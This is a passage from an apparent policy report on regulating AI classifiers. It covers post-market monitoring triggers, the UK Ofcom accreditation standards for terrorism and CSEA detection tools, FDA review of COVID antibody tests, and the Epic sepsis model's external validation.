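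Coleman and Pencina propose something similar for hospitals, a shared registry in which all the users of an AI device pool anonymous summaries of its performance. If one hospital's results are much worse than the others', the cause may be its patients or procedures rather than the software. They would also have some devices repeat their original premarket test at growing intervals, which would detect changes in the model but not changes in the conditions in which it is used. Their scheme is voluntary and relies on manufacturers' fear of lawsuits, which could equally discourage a company from looking for its own errors. A mandatory scheme should therefore copy the FDA's rule that filing a report is not an admission of fault.

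American regulators are only beginning to set up such monitoring for medical AI. On December 3, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Two weeks earlier, its president, Marcus Schabacker, had urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Deployers of classifiers should have to answer both questions in writing before they switch one on.

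### When to correct, suspend or withdraw

Monitoring achieves little unless certain results force someone to act. For the suicide-risk classifier, whose goals are a sensitivity of at least 85% and a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, the triggers might be these:

| Action | Trigger | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A quarterly audit estimates sensitivity below 85%, or the false positive rate averages more than 0.1% over a month | The developer, within 30 days, after warning every deployer |
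| Suspension of the current version | The whole confidence interval for sensitivity is below 85%, or the planted conversations show that the classifier has stopped working | The deployer, on the same day |
| Withdrawal of clearance | No version meets both goals within six months, or the developer has concealed errors | The regulator |

If each audit covers 44,000 conversations, a classifier whose true sensitivity is still 90% would trigger a correction by chance in only a few audits out of a hundred. The limit for suspension is deliberately harder to reach, because a company should not switch off a safeguard over a few misses that could be due to chance.

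A single death should lead to an investigation but not automatically to suspension. A regulator that accepts 90% sensitivity accepts 100 misses a day, and some of the people missed may die even though the classifier is performing as promised. The investigation should determine whether the missed conversation belongs to a pattern of misses, such as those caused by a new slang term, that the developer can find elsewhere and fix.

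The effects of suspension also depend on the product. A university can switch off a faulty essay detector at once, and the worst result is that some cheating goes unnoticed. If the chatbot company switched off its suicide-risk classifier, it would miss all 1,000 people a day instead of 100. It should instead return to the previous version, or lower the threshold and bring in more reviewers until a corrected version is ready. For a filter that guards a chatbot against weapons requests, there may be no safe fallback, in which case the deployer would have to stop the chatbot from answering questions in that field or take it offline.

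## The United Kingdom's accreditation scheme for detection tools

The United Kingdom has the closest working example of premarket review for content classifiers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice ordering a social media, messaging or search company to use a particular tool to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse content. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, must first have accredited the tool against "minimum standards of accuracy".

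Developers can sell a tool and platforms can use it without accreditation. The scheme limits what the regulator can impose on a platform, unlike FDA clearance, which limits what a manufacturer can sell. Ofcom states in its draft standards that accreditation does not mean it has approved a tool or endorsed its use.

The standards took almost three years to appear. Ofcom ran its *Technology Notices consultation* from December 2024 to March 2025 and published its advice to the government, with a complete draft of the standards, on May 8, 2026. The government published the standards on September 4 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology did not have to follow Ofcom's draft, so applicants should check every pass mark against the September text.

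In *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, Martin (2026) reported on November 16 that the standards were in force but Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. PUBLIC, the consultancy that Ofcom hired to study the scheme's feasibility, estimated that Ofcom would need 6 to 14 months to design and set up the scheme, and that each accreditation would then take 4 to 9 months. If the set-up began when the standards appeared, then by these estimates Ofcom would accredit the first tool between mid-2027 and the summer of 2028.

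### From accreditation to an order

Ofcom also publishes codes of practice, which recommend measures that platforms can take to comply with the Act. The codes cannot recommend software that analyses private messages. A Technology Notice can require a platform to scan private messages for child abuse content, though it can cover terrorism content only where users post it publicly. The notice is therefore the more intrusive power, and Parliament attached more conditions to it. As Ofcom describes them, the steps after accreditation are:

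1. Ofcom appoints a "skilled person", an expert who reports on whether to issue a notice and what it should require.
2. Ofcom sends the company a warning notice, and the company can respond.
3. Ofcom decides whether the order is necessary and proportionate. It must consider how common the content is on the service, how much harm it does, and what the company already does about it. It must also consider the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether something less intrusive would achieve a significant reduction.
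4. Ofcom issues the notice, which can stay in effect for up to 36 months after the deadline for compliance, and reviews the company's compliance before it ends.

The company may have human moderators check what the tool finds. Ofcom can also require a complaints procedure for users whose posts the company takes down.

A second kind of notice requires a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain a tool that meets the standards, for use against child abuse content. In their response to the consultation, the academics Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn objected that this carries similar risks to users' rights, yet the Act does not require Ofcom to weigh the same rights factors before issuing the notice. Ofcom now acknowledges in its guidance that it would typically consider free expression and privacy here too. This protects users less than a specific duty in the Act would, because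 Ofcom can revise its guidance, although human rights law binds Ofcom either way.

### How the scoring works

An applicant submits documents, and an assessor grades them. Ofcom calls this an audit-based assessment. Its draft has 16 objectives, grouped under four principles:

| Principle | What the developer must document | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Test results, including the false positive rate; quality of the data; consistent results; checks against expert judgement | 30% |
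| Fairness | Efforts to find and reduce bias; careful data processing; whether Ofcom and platforms can understand the tool's decisions | 30% |
| Robustness | Secure development; stable performance over time; recovery from failures; reliability on different services and devices; resistance to attack | 30% |
| Maintainability | Management of risks and updates; quality assurance; data retention; use of customer feedback | 10% |

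Each objective has several questions, which Ofcom sets separately and can change. The assessor gives 5 points for an answer with robust and comprehensive evidence and 1 point for evidence with notable limitations. An answer gets 0 if the evidence is missing or appears misleading or inaccurate. The score for an objective is:

score = 100 × points earned ÷ (5 × number of questions)

The tool must score at least 80 on the performance metrics objective and at least 40 on every other objective. It must also score at least 60 overall and at least 60 on each principle, calculated from all the questions under that principle.

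Suppose the performance objective has five questions. Grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 add up to 21 of 25 points, a score of 84, and the tool passes. If one more answer has notable limitations, the grades are 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the score falls to 68, and the tool fails. Now suppose the other three objectives under technical performance also have five questions each:

| Objective | Grades | Score | Pass mark |
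|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 84 | 80 |
| Dataset quality | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 52 | 40 |
| Reproducible performance | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 52 | 40 |
| Secondary validation | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 52 | 40 |
| Whole principle | 60 of 100 points | 60 | 60 |

This tool just passes, although the assessor found notable limitations in half of the answers. In general, a developer who gets no zeros needs full marks on three quarters of the questions about performance metrics, half of those under each principle and a quarter of those under each of the other objectives.

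Ofcom made the scoring stricter after the consultation. It raised the pass mark for performance metrics above the other pass marks and required evidence on the false positive rate. It also required tools to pass every objective, so a developer can't offset a very poor score on bias with a good one on security.

Grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 give exactly 80, so a developer could apparently pass the performance objective after giving a misleading answer to one of its questions. A regulator that copies the scheme should make a misleading answer an automatic failure. The overall pass mark can never change the outcome, because a weighted average of four scores that are all at least 60 is also at least 60.

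A larger gap arises when developers had no access to the data behind their tool, which can easily happen when the data are illegal images. If such a developer has a valid reason for lacking evidence, Ofcom can leave the affected questions out of the score. This exception covers secondary validation and two of the three fairness objectives (bias and data processing). A developer excused from both fairness objectives could pass on fairness just by explaining how the tool reaches its decisions, without any evidence on whether it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

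### A high mark without a low error rate

The marks measure the quality of the evidence. The draft sets no maximum error rate, so the developer judges how many errors are acceptable. Under the performance objective, the results must show that the tool can detect the content, and the developer must have used them to decide that the tool is suitable for the services it was designed for.

Suppose one tool wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless photos but scores 68 for performance metrics because its developer kept poor records. Another wrongly flags 1 in 100 and scores 100 because its developer documented this perfectly. On a service where people share 10 million harmless photos a day, the first tool would produce 100 false flags a day and the second 100,000, yet only the second could be accredited. An assessor might refuse full marks to a developer who called the second tool suitable for such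 a service, but the standards contain no figure to support that decision.

Ofcom expects that if no tool passes, it will probably be because none was accurate enough. Poor documentation would explain that result equally well.

The main argument for this approach is that the right error rate depends on the service, and Ofcom does not know at accreditation which service will use the tool. The standards also have to cover very different products, from hash matching for known images to classifiers that detect posts encouraging terrorism. Ofcom says it would consider a tool's false positive rate when deciding whether to issue a notice, and that it might then arrange an independent test of whether the tool suits the platform.

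This is a good argument against one error rate for all tools, but a weaker one against a separate limit for each intended use. The FDA set a sensitivity goal for skin-cancer software without knowing which clinics would buy it, because the intended use described the patients and the doctors. Applicants would state a tool's intended purpose on Ofcom's illustrative application form, so Ofcom could set limits in the same way. For example, it could set one limit for classifiers that look for new abuse images in public posts and a stricter one for those that scan private messages.

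### Why Ofcom left out independent testing

In 2024, Ofcom proposed a possible second stage for tools that passed the audit. Ofcom or an outside assessor would run all tools of the same type on the same test data, and each would have to meet performance thresholds based on benchmarking. Ofcom's 2024 annexes discuss how to obtain the data, keep them current and reduce the risk that developers had already used them to build their tools. This second stage would have been much closer to a diagnostic accuracy study than the audit.

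Ofcom did not recommend mandatory testing of detection tools in 2026. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) describes the decision as a rejection for now, on legal, technical and cost grounds.

The legal difficulty is greatest for child abuse images. Some organisations may lawfully hold them for defined purposes, but PUBLIC found that few are eligible. A tester would need a formal agreement with one of them, a secure site and strict control over who sees the material. The National Crime Agency, which investigates child abuse, told Ofcom that testing every tool on the same data, including real images, could build trust in the results. It also asked who would supply, check and store the data legally.

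The technical problem is how to run the tools on the test data. An outside organisation could run the tests, developers could connect to the data remotely, or developers could hand over their software for Ofcom to run in a closed environment. PUBLIC thought that child abuse images would probably require a tightly controlled environment, and the people it interviewed preferred one on the tester's own premises to a cloud service. Videos, text, web addresses and hashes would each need separate test sets.

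PUBLIC based its cost estimates on 24 interviews, seven survey responses and published documents. They cover the cost of running the scheme:

| | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year of accreditation | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants per period. The number would affect staffing but have little effect on other costs, because a secure test site costs about the same for one tool as for many. If those applicants came over four years, with the annual costs recurring each year, testing would add between £22,000 and £235,000 per applicant. The upper figure would deter a start-up that had to pay it, but it is modest for a government that wants the power to order a company to scan millions of people's messages.

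Ofcom also feared that testing would discourage applications. Developers apply voluntarily, and if none does, Ofcom can't order any platform to use a tool. It therefore tried to keep the standards no higher than necessary.

Videntifier, which makes detection tools, suggested a compromise for hash matching, in which developers would test their own products against named industry databases or a standard test database. Ofcom replied that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly or had used extra processing to make their tools look more accurate. This objection is sound, but it applies even more strongly to the scheme Ofcom chose, in which developers also pick the data, so it supports independent testing.

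The problem of illegal data also affects only measuring sensitivity, which requires illegal images. Measuring the false positive rate requires only harmless images, so an independent tester could do it for every tool without holding any abuse images. The test collection should include difficult cases, such as family photographs from a beach and legal pornography with young-looking adults, and the tester would need proper permission to use them.

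A tool that flagged nothing would get a perfect score on this test, so the tester would have to use the same version and threshold that the developer used to measure sensitivity. An organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images could later check the sensitivity too. The law restricts possession of terrorism content less, so Ofcom could have started full testing with terrorism content, although it is harder to label because the correct label often depends on context.

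### Human rights and encryption

Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society, the Open Rights Group, the social network X and others told Ofcom that the accreditation process gave too little weight to human rights. Several wanted a human rights assessment of every tool before accreditation. One model for this was REPHRAIN, a framework that researchers developed under a government programme to evaluate tools for detecting child abuse material in encrypted services.

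Ofcom agreed that such an assessment is necessary but would carry it out when it considers a notice, because only then will it know which service would use the tool, on what content and with what safeguards. X argued that developers should hear about conflicts with other laws earlier, while they can still change the product. Ofcom gave much the same answer about privacy law, though it reserved the right to reject a tool if a court or the data protection regulator found that its developer had broken that law.

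Ofcom's position is reasonable for many tools, because the same image classifier may be acceptable on public posts but not in private family chats. Similarly, the suicide-risk classifier might deserve clearance for human review but not for automatic police calls. Device regulators handle this by clearing a product for a stated use, which lets them weigh much of its benefit and harm in advance. Ofcom accredits a tool without limiting where it may later require its use, so it must leave nearly all of that weighing until it decides whether to require the tool.

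The dispute is sharpest over end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. A tool could check a picture on the user's phone before the app encrypts it, a method called client-side scanning. Supporters say nothing else can find abuse images in encrypted chats, but many security researchers say the method defeats the purpose of encryption. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the next year after heavy criticism.

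Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that Technology Notices would effectively end access to encrypted messaging in the United Kingdom and would breach the rights to privacy and free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. One respondent to the consultation wanted Ofcom to automatically reject any tool that would undermine encryption.

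Ofcom declined to rule out any type of technology, saying that the Act contains no such limit and that the standards measure accuracy independently of any particular setting. On November 16, 2026, it said it had no power to regulate devices and left client-side scanning out of its new code measures, which have their own criteria for detection software. As Martin points out, this leaves client-side scanning to the Technology Notice regime.

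Accuracy can't settle this dispute, because people who object to any scanning of private messages would object even to a tool that made no mistakes. But an assessor could record at accreditation whether a tool has to run on users' phones and whether an attacker could reconstruct pictures from the hashes it stores there, both of which depend largely on the tool's design. The Open Rights Group and the Internet Society both raised the risk of reconstruction. If the accreditation report covered these points, Ofcom and the platform would have the evidence before any warning notice.

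### Small firms and vendor lock-in

The detection tool makers Videntifier and Cyacomb, and Ukie, the trade body for British video games, were among those who worried about the cost of accreditation for small developers. Ofcom answered that nobody has to apply, and that firms with good development records should not find the process unduly burdensome. It would accept evidence that companies already produce for other regulators, such as the error indicators that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act. After Cyacomb pointed out that new tools may never have run on a large service, Ofcom also changed the draft to let developers rely on tests where they have no record of use.

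Cyacomb also suggested that Ofcom accredit hash matching in general instead of assessing each product, which would have been much cheaper for developers. Ofcom refused because the standards are meant to establish that a particular developer has taken steps to make its product accurate. When the FDA refused to exempt radiology software, it similarly reasoned that success with one product is poor evidence about the next.

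One respondent feared that if Ofcom accredited only a few tools, their makers would form an oligopoly, raise prices and lock platforms into their products. Ofcom accepted that few tools might pass but said this could happen under any voluntary scheme. Where several accredited tools would suit a service, it plans to let the company choose among them if appropriate, and it will consider the cost before issuing a notice. Neither step would help much if only one tool passed, since its maker could charge a high price to a company legally required to use it. The respondent wanted Ofcom to give priority to open-source tools, which would reduce this risk. Ofcom has not decided on priorities, but an open-source tool will need an identifiable owner responsible for maintaining it.

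Other respondents thought platforms' in-house tools work best, because platforms build them around their own users and data. Ofcom said a notice would probably be unnecessary if such a tool were effective enough. This gives platforms a reason to collect good evidence about their own classifiers even if they never apply for accreditation.

It is uncertain whether enough developers will apply. Those PUBLIC consulted said it would depend on commercial benefits, such as greater credibility and an advantage in winning contracts. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child abuse images online, and the children's charity NSPCC wanted accreditation to become a respected public mark of quality. Ofcom rejected that comparison because accreditation shows only that Ofcom could consider a tool for a notice. Ofcom's description is accurate, since the audit sets no error rate, but it gives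 developers less reason to pay for an audit.

### The steps it shares with device review

The scheme asks about most of the subjects that a device regulator would, but it requires much less proof:

| Step in device review | British scheme |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The illustrative application form asks for the tool's purpose |
| Reference standard | The developer compares results with expert judgement where possible; there is no common method |
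| Performance goal | None |
| Accuracy study | The developer's own tests, on data it chooses |
| Independent testing | None for accreditation; possible before a notice |
| Change control | The developer documents how it manages updates; Ofcom has yet to decide which ones need re-accreditation |
| Post-market surveillance | The developer monitors performance, and Ofcom reviews compliance with each notice; the draft has no deadlines for reporting errors |

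The audit is closer to an inspection of a manufacturer's quality management system than to the trial of IDx-DR. A good audit can find careless testing and missing records, but it can't show that a classifier works on new material, because nobody outside the company has to run the classifier.

The most important rules Ofcom has yet to write are those for updates. PUBLIC describes a proposal for accreditation to last four years, and suggests tying it to one version of a tool. Under this approach, Ofcom could not require a significantly updated version until it was accredited, but the old version would remain accredited until the four years ended. A platform under a notice might then have to keep using a version that offenders had learned to evade during the four to nine months it took to assess a better one.

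A platform could also be using a tool whose tests were seven years old, if Ofcom issued a notice just before the accreditation expired and the notice stayed in effect for its full 36 months. Ofcom could avoid this by ending a notice when the accreditation lapses. It could address updates by approving a change control plan at accreditation and requiring the developer to test each new version against the plan's terms.

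## What premarket review has done for the quality of medical tests

The argument for requiring more proof than Ofcom does assumes that premarket review keeps bad medical tests off the market. This is hard to check because rejected products never reach patients, so nobody can count the harm they would have done. The closest thing to an experiment came in the spring of 2020, when the FDA stopped reviewing one kind of test before sale and then resumed.

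### Seven weeks without review

COVID-19 antibody tests check blood for signs of a past infection. On March 16, 2020, the FDA announced that manufacturers could sell these tests without first submitting their data, as long as they checked the accuracy themselves and notified the agency. Two senior FDA officials, Shah and Shuren, later explained in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency had accepted the risk because doctors were not supposed to use the tests to diagnose a current infection. The policy also limited the tests' use to laboratories with a suitable federal certificate.

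The number of COVID-19 antibody tests on the market rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 a month later, according to MD+DI's *FDA Lays Out Flaws Made in Initial Antibody Testing Guidance*. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of the sellers had previously marketed scar lotion or "male enhancement powder", and that several falsely claimed FDA approval. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that the manufacturer advertised as 97% specific. Their actual specificity was close to 20%, so about four in five uninfected people would have tested positive.

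The FDA reversed the policy on May 4, giving manufacturers ten business days to apply for emergency authorization and submit their data. The agency set thresholds of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, on at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples. It had also arranged for the National Cancer Institute to test products independently, on a panel of 30 positive and 80 negative samples, according to Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*. By May 4, the institute had sent the FDA results for 13 kits. Shah and Shuren wrote that a "concerning number" of tests were performing poorly or being promoted by sellers for the wrong purpose.

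By the spring of 2021 the FDA had barred 240 tests from distribution, though West and colleagues note that it never recalled the kits already sold. Not all 240 were proven failures, because the FDA also removed tests whose manufacturers had withdrawn them or had not obtained authorization, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA removes tests from list of antibody tests under review*.

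Side-by-side laboratory comparisons provide better evidence of quality. In the Netherlands, 41 laboratories pooled their results on 47 tests. *Increasing the Efficiency of a National Laboratory Response to COVID-19* reports that only three of the tests for IgG, the longer-lasting type of antibody, met criteria set in advance for hospital patients. *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays* (Dimech, Curley and colleagues, 2023) reports sensitivities from 60% to 100% and specificities from 56% to 100%, differences that buyers could not have identified from the advertisements.

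In February 2021 the FDA's Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that the March policy "was flawed" and that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed the tests to be sold without review. MedTech Dive reported that they also blamed government officials for promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

That is one of several reasons not to generalise too freely from the episode. Demand was extraordinary, the virus was new, and manufacturers had few blood samples with known answers to test on. Products would probably have improved over those months anyway, and there was no comparison group of similar tests that had to pass review from the start. The episode does show that requiring notification without checking the data can let many bad products onto the market very quickly, and most developers of content classifiers do not have to notify anyone.

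Authorized tests could also be faulty. In June 2020 the FDA withdrew its authorization of a Chembio test because of the institute's results. It also withdrew authorization for an Autobio test that had performed badly at a government laboratory, according to the association's *FDA revokes authorization for antibody test*. Both faults were found because someone other than the manufacturer ran the test, a step that Ofcom left out.

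The new thresholds were also modest. A test could meet them by correctly classifying 27 of 30 positive samples and 72 of 75 negative ones, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 73% and a true specificity as low as 89%. If 50 of 1,000 people had been infected, even a test that really had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would give 45 true positives and about 48 false positives. Shah and Shuren warned about this effect and suggested that some people might need two tests.

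Strict review also has drawbacks in an emergency. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* cites an estimate that rapid home tests for current infection would have averted 117,000 deaths if Americans had had them from June 2020. Rinehart attributes the tests' late arrival to several causes, so the estimate does not measure the harm done by review alone.

### A sepsis model that skipped review

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, and doctors often recognise it late. Epic Systems sells patient record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review.

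Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, who had 38,455 stays between them. At an alert threshold of 6, the published figures give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
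| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had started treatment in time for most of the patients it detected. It detected 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, or about one for every 38 alerts.

Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. Much of the gap comes from the reference standard. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, which is of no use to those doctors. The Michigan team used clinical criteria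 to identify sepsis and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan's figure is thus not the model's true accuracy, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figure had little idea how accurate the model would be for its own patients.

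A reviewer who asked how Epic had established the correct answers would have had a good chance of spotting the problem from the documentation alone. A moderation classifier tested against a platform's past decisions has the same weakness.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and compared both versions with the thresholds set to catch 60% of cases:

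| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. But the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could have missed far more patients than it expected.

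The 60% sensitivity figure also omits some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

Outside scrutiny probably helped to produce a better product without any order from a regulator. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, while 95 were using the new one.

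The FDA stated in 2022 that software that gives a risk score for a condition should count as a device. In 2024, MedTech Dive reported the agency's first authorization of a sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. CITI Program, which trains research staff, says sepsis alerts still count as devices under the January 2026 guidance.

### How much evidence clearance requires

Hospitals would not necessarily have known much more about their software if they had bought only cleared products. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024.

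| What the documents report | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 56% |
| No such study | 218 | 24% |
| Nothing either way | 180 | 20% |
| A study known to be prospective, including randomised trials | 53 | 6% |
| Results by sex | 145 | 16% |
| Results by age | 117 | 13% |
| A figure for sensitivity | 183 | 20% |

Prospective studies matter because they collect cases after the product is finished, so the developer can't have tuned the product to them. About half of the reported studies did not give their design, so more of them may have been prospective. The FDA also sees confidential data that never appear in its summaries. Even so, a hospital choosing between two cleared products usually can't compare their sensitivity, let alone their performance on older women.

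Data from more than one hospital are also scarce. Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford examined 130 AI devices in 2021 and found no public report of testing at several sites for 93 of them. Kim cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 radiology systems did worse on outside data than on the developers' own data. The loss was small for about half the systems, but more than 20% for a few.

Counts like these depend heavily on what qualifies as clinical evidence. Another study that Kim cites found that only 3% of AI devices disclosed a clinical trial, far below the 56% with some kind of clinical performance study. Lunde counts only evidence on patient outcomes and finds it for three of 1,357 devices. That figure doesn't measure how many devices are accurate. A radiology flag can be accurate and still leave patients no better off, because the benefit depends on what the hospital does next.

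Some evidence suggests that reviewers hold manufacturers to a minimum level of accuracy. Thompson (2023), in *Unpacking Averages*, extracted 2,335 accuracy figures from about 570 summaries of devices cleared through 510(k). About 58% of the figures were 95% or higher, and few sensitivities or specificities were below 70%. Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, warns that most summaries contain no such data and that firms with good results are more likely to publish them. The pattern could therefore reflect what companies choose to disclose as much as what the FDA accepts.

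### Equivalent to what?

Under 510(k), a manufacturer compares its product with a predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. Critics call the accumulation of small differences along such a chain "predicate creep".

Kim traces the example of WRDensity, which was cleared in 2020 and uses AI to assess the density of breast tissue on a mammogram. Its chain of predicates soon moves from AI to conventional products and goes back to 1991, where the FDA's records for it stop. Windecker and colleagues point out that the agency also lets manufacturers use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

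Two classifiers that the FDA considers equivalent can be very different. On April 30, 2026, for example, the FDA cleared a sepsis product from Bayesian Health with Sepsis ImmunoScore as its predicate.

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's device |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture | Adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
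| Timing | One prediction | Continuous monitoring |
| Inputs | Up to 22 measurements | 115 items from the patient's record |
| Output | A score and one of four risk categories | A flag for high risk |

Sepsis is much rarer among all adult patients than among those whom a doctor already suspects of having it. The share of correct alerts from the first product is therefore a very poor guide to the share from the second. Comparing the two products provides almost no evidence of the second's accuracy, so a manufacturer in this position needs its own accuracy data, which the FDA can request.

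Kim thinks this is true of trained models in general. Two models of the same design may behave differently, unlike two catheters of the same shape and material. When researchers retrained the language model BERT several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. If similar construction is no evidence of similar performance, every model needs its own test. The five largest categories of AI device, which hold nearly half of all those cleared, have no special controls relevant to AI that would require one.

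This criticism of the legal standard is convincing, but Kim goes too far in calling the process "rubber-stamping". The FDA had put on hold all the radiology applications it cited in April 2026, partly because of faulty testing. The law may allow clearance without a test, but for that software, at least, reviewers demanded tests and read the results. Kim's larger remedies are to regulate medical AI as the FDA regulates drugs, or to create a separate centre for it.

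### Do better-tested devices fail less often?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for a link between testing and recalls in 950 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, some many times, for 182 recall events in all. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

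In the same analysis, the type of company had a larger effect. Devices from publicly traded firms had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and those firms accounted for 92% of recall events but only 53% of devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these firms to launch early. Large firms may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults, so some of the recalls may reflect diligence.

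The researchers adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. Ren and colleagues show why that could matter:

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Documents do not say | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

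Untested devices were three times as likely to be recalled in the raw figures, but most of that difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and other features. Hardware raised the recall rate more than fourfold. For a typical radiology product with both software and hardware, their model predicts a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty around each figure is several times larger than the gap. They still conclude that missing evidence is associated with a higher risk of recall, but they required only an 80% probability that an effect was real.

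Neither study can show that testing prevents recalls, because a careful manufacturer may both run more studies and build better products. In the data from Lee and colleagues, recalled devices with prospective trials averaged about as many recalls each (2.0) as those tested only on old data (1.9). Both studies rely on public summaries, so some devices counted as untested may have had confidential tests. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault, so a classifier that misses a tenth more cases than its maker claimed may never appear in these figures.

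### What review catches and what gets past it

The recall studies covered only devices that had been through the FDA's process, so they compare products with more and less evidence behind them and provide no data on products that skipped review. The evidence that review works is narrower. Review has caught products that did not perform as the maker claimed when someone outside the company ran them or examined the data closely. About 110 blood samples per kit were enough for the National Cancer Institute to identify bad antibody tests, including some that the FDA had authorized based on paperwork.

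Premarket review has a much worse record of checking how a product performs on data other than the developer's own, in particular groups of patients, or when busy staff use it. Regulators have often cleared products without requiring public evidence on any of these. Some products are also not reviewed at all, which is how a model that missed two thirds of sepsis cases at one hospital system came to be used in hundreds of others.

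## How a clearance requirement would change what developers do

A clearance requirement would affect which classifiers developers build, what they claim about them and whether they offer them. Nobody has measured these effects for classifiers, but economists have measured several of them for medical devices.

### The cost of going first

Ariel Stern, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared how long successive products of the same kind spent in FDA review. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the first product took 34% longer than those that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. By a rough calculation, a delay that long adds up to at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. According to an earlier summary with the same title (Stern, 2014), the study period was 1977 to 2007, and firms short of money were 25% to 52% less common among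 those with the first product than among those that followed.

The delay seems to have come mainly from uncertainty about what evidence the FDA wanted, and had little to do with how new the technology was. The FDA first approved implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, in 1983. Yet modified versions that received new product codes from 1998 onwards still faced a delay, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of that drop may have other causes, since the FDA probably wrote guidance for products it already understood well.

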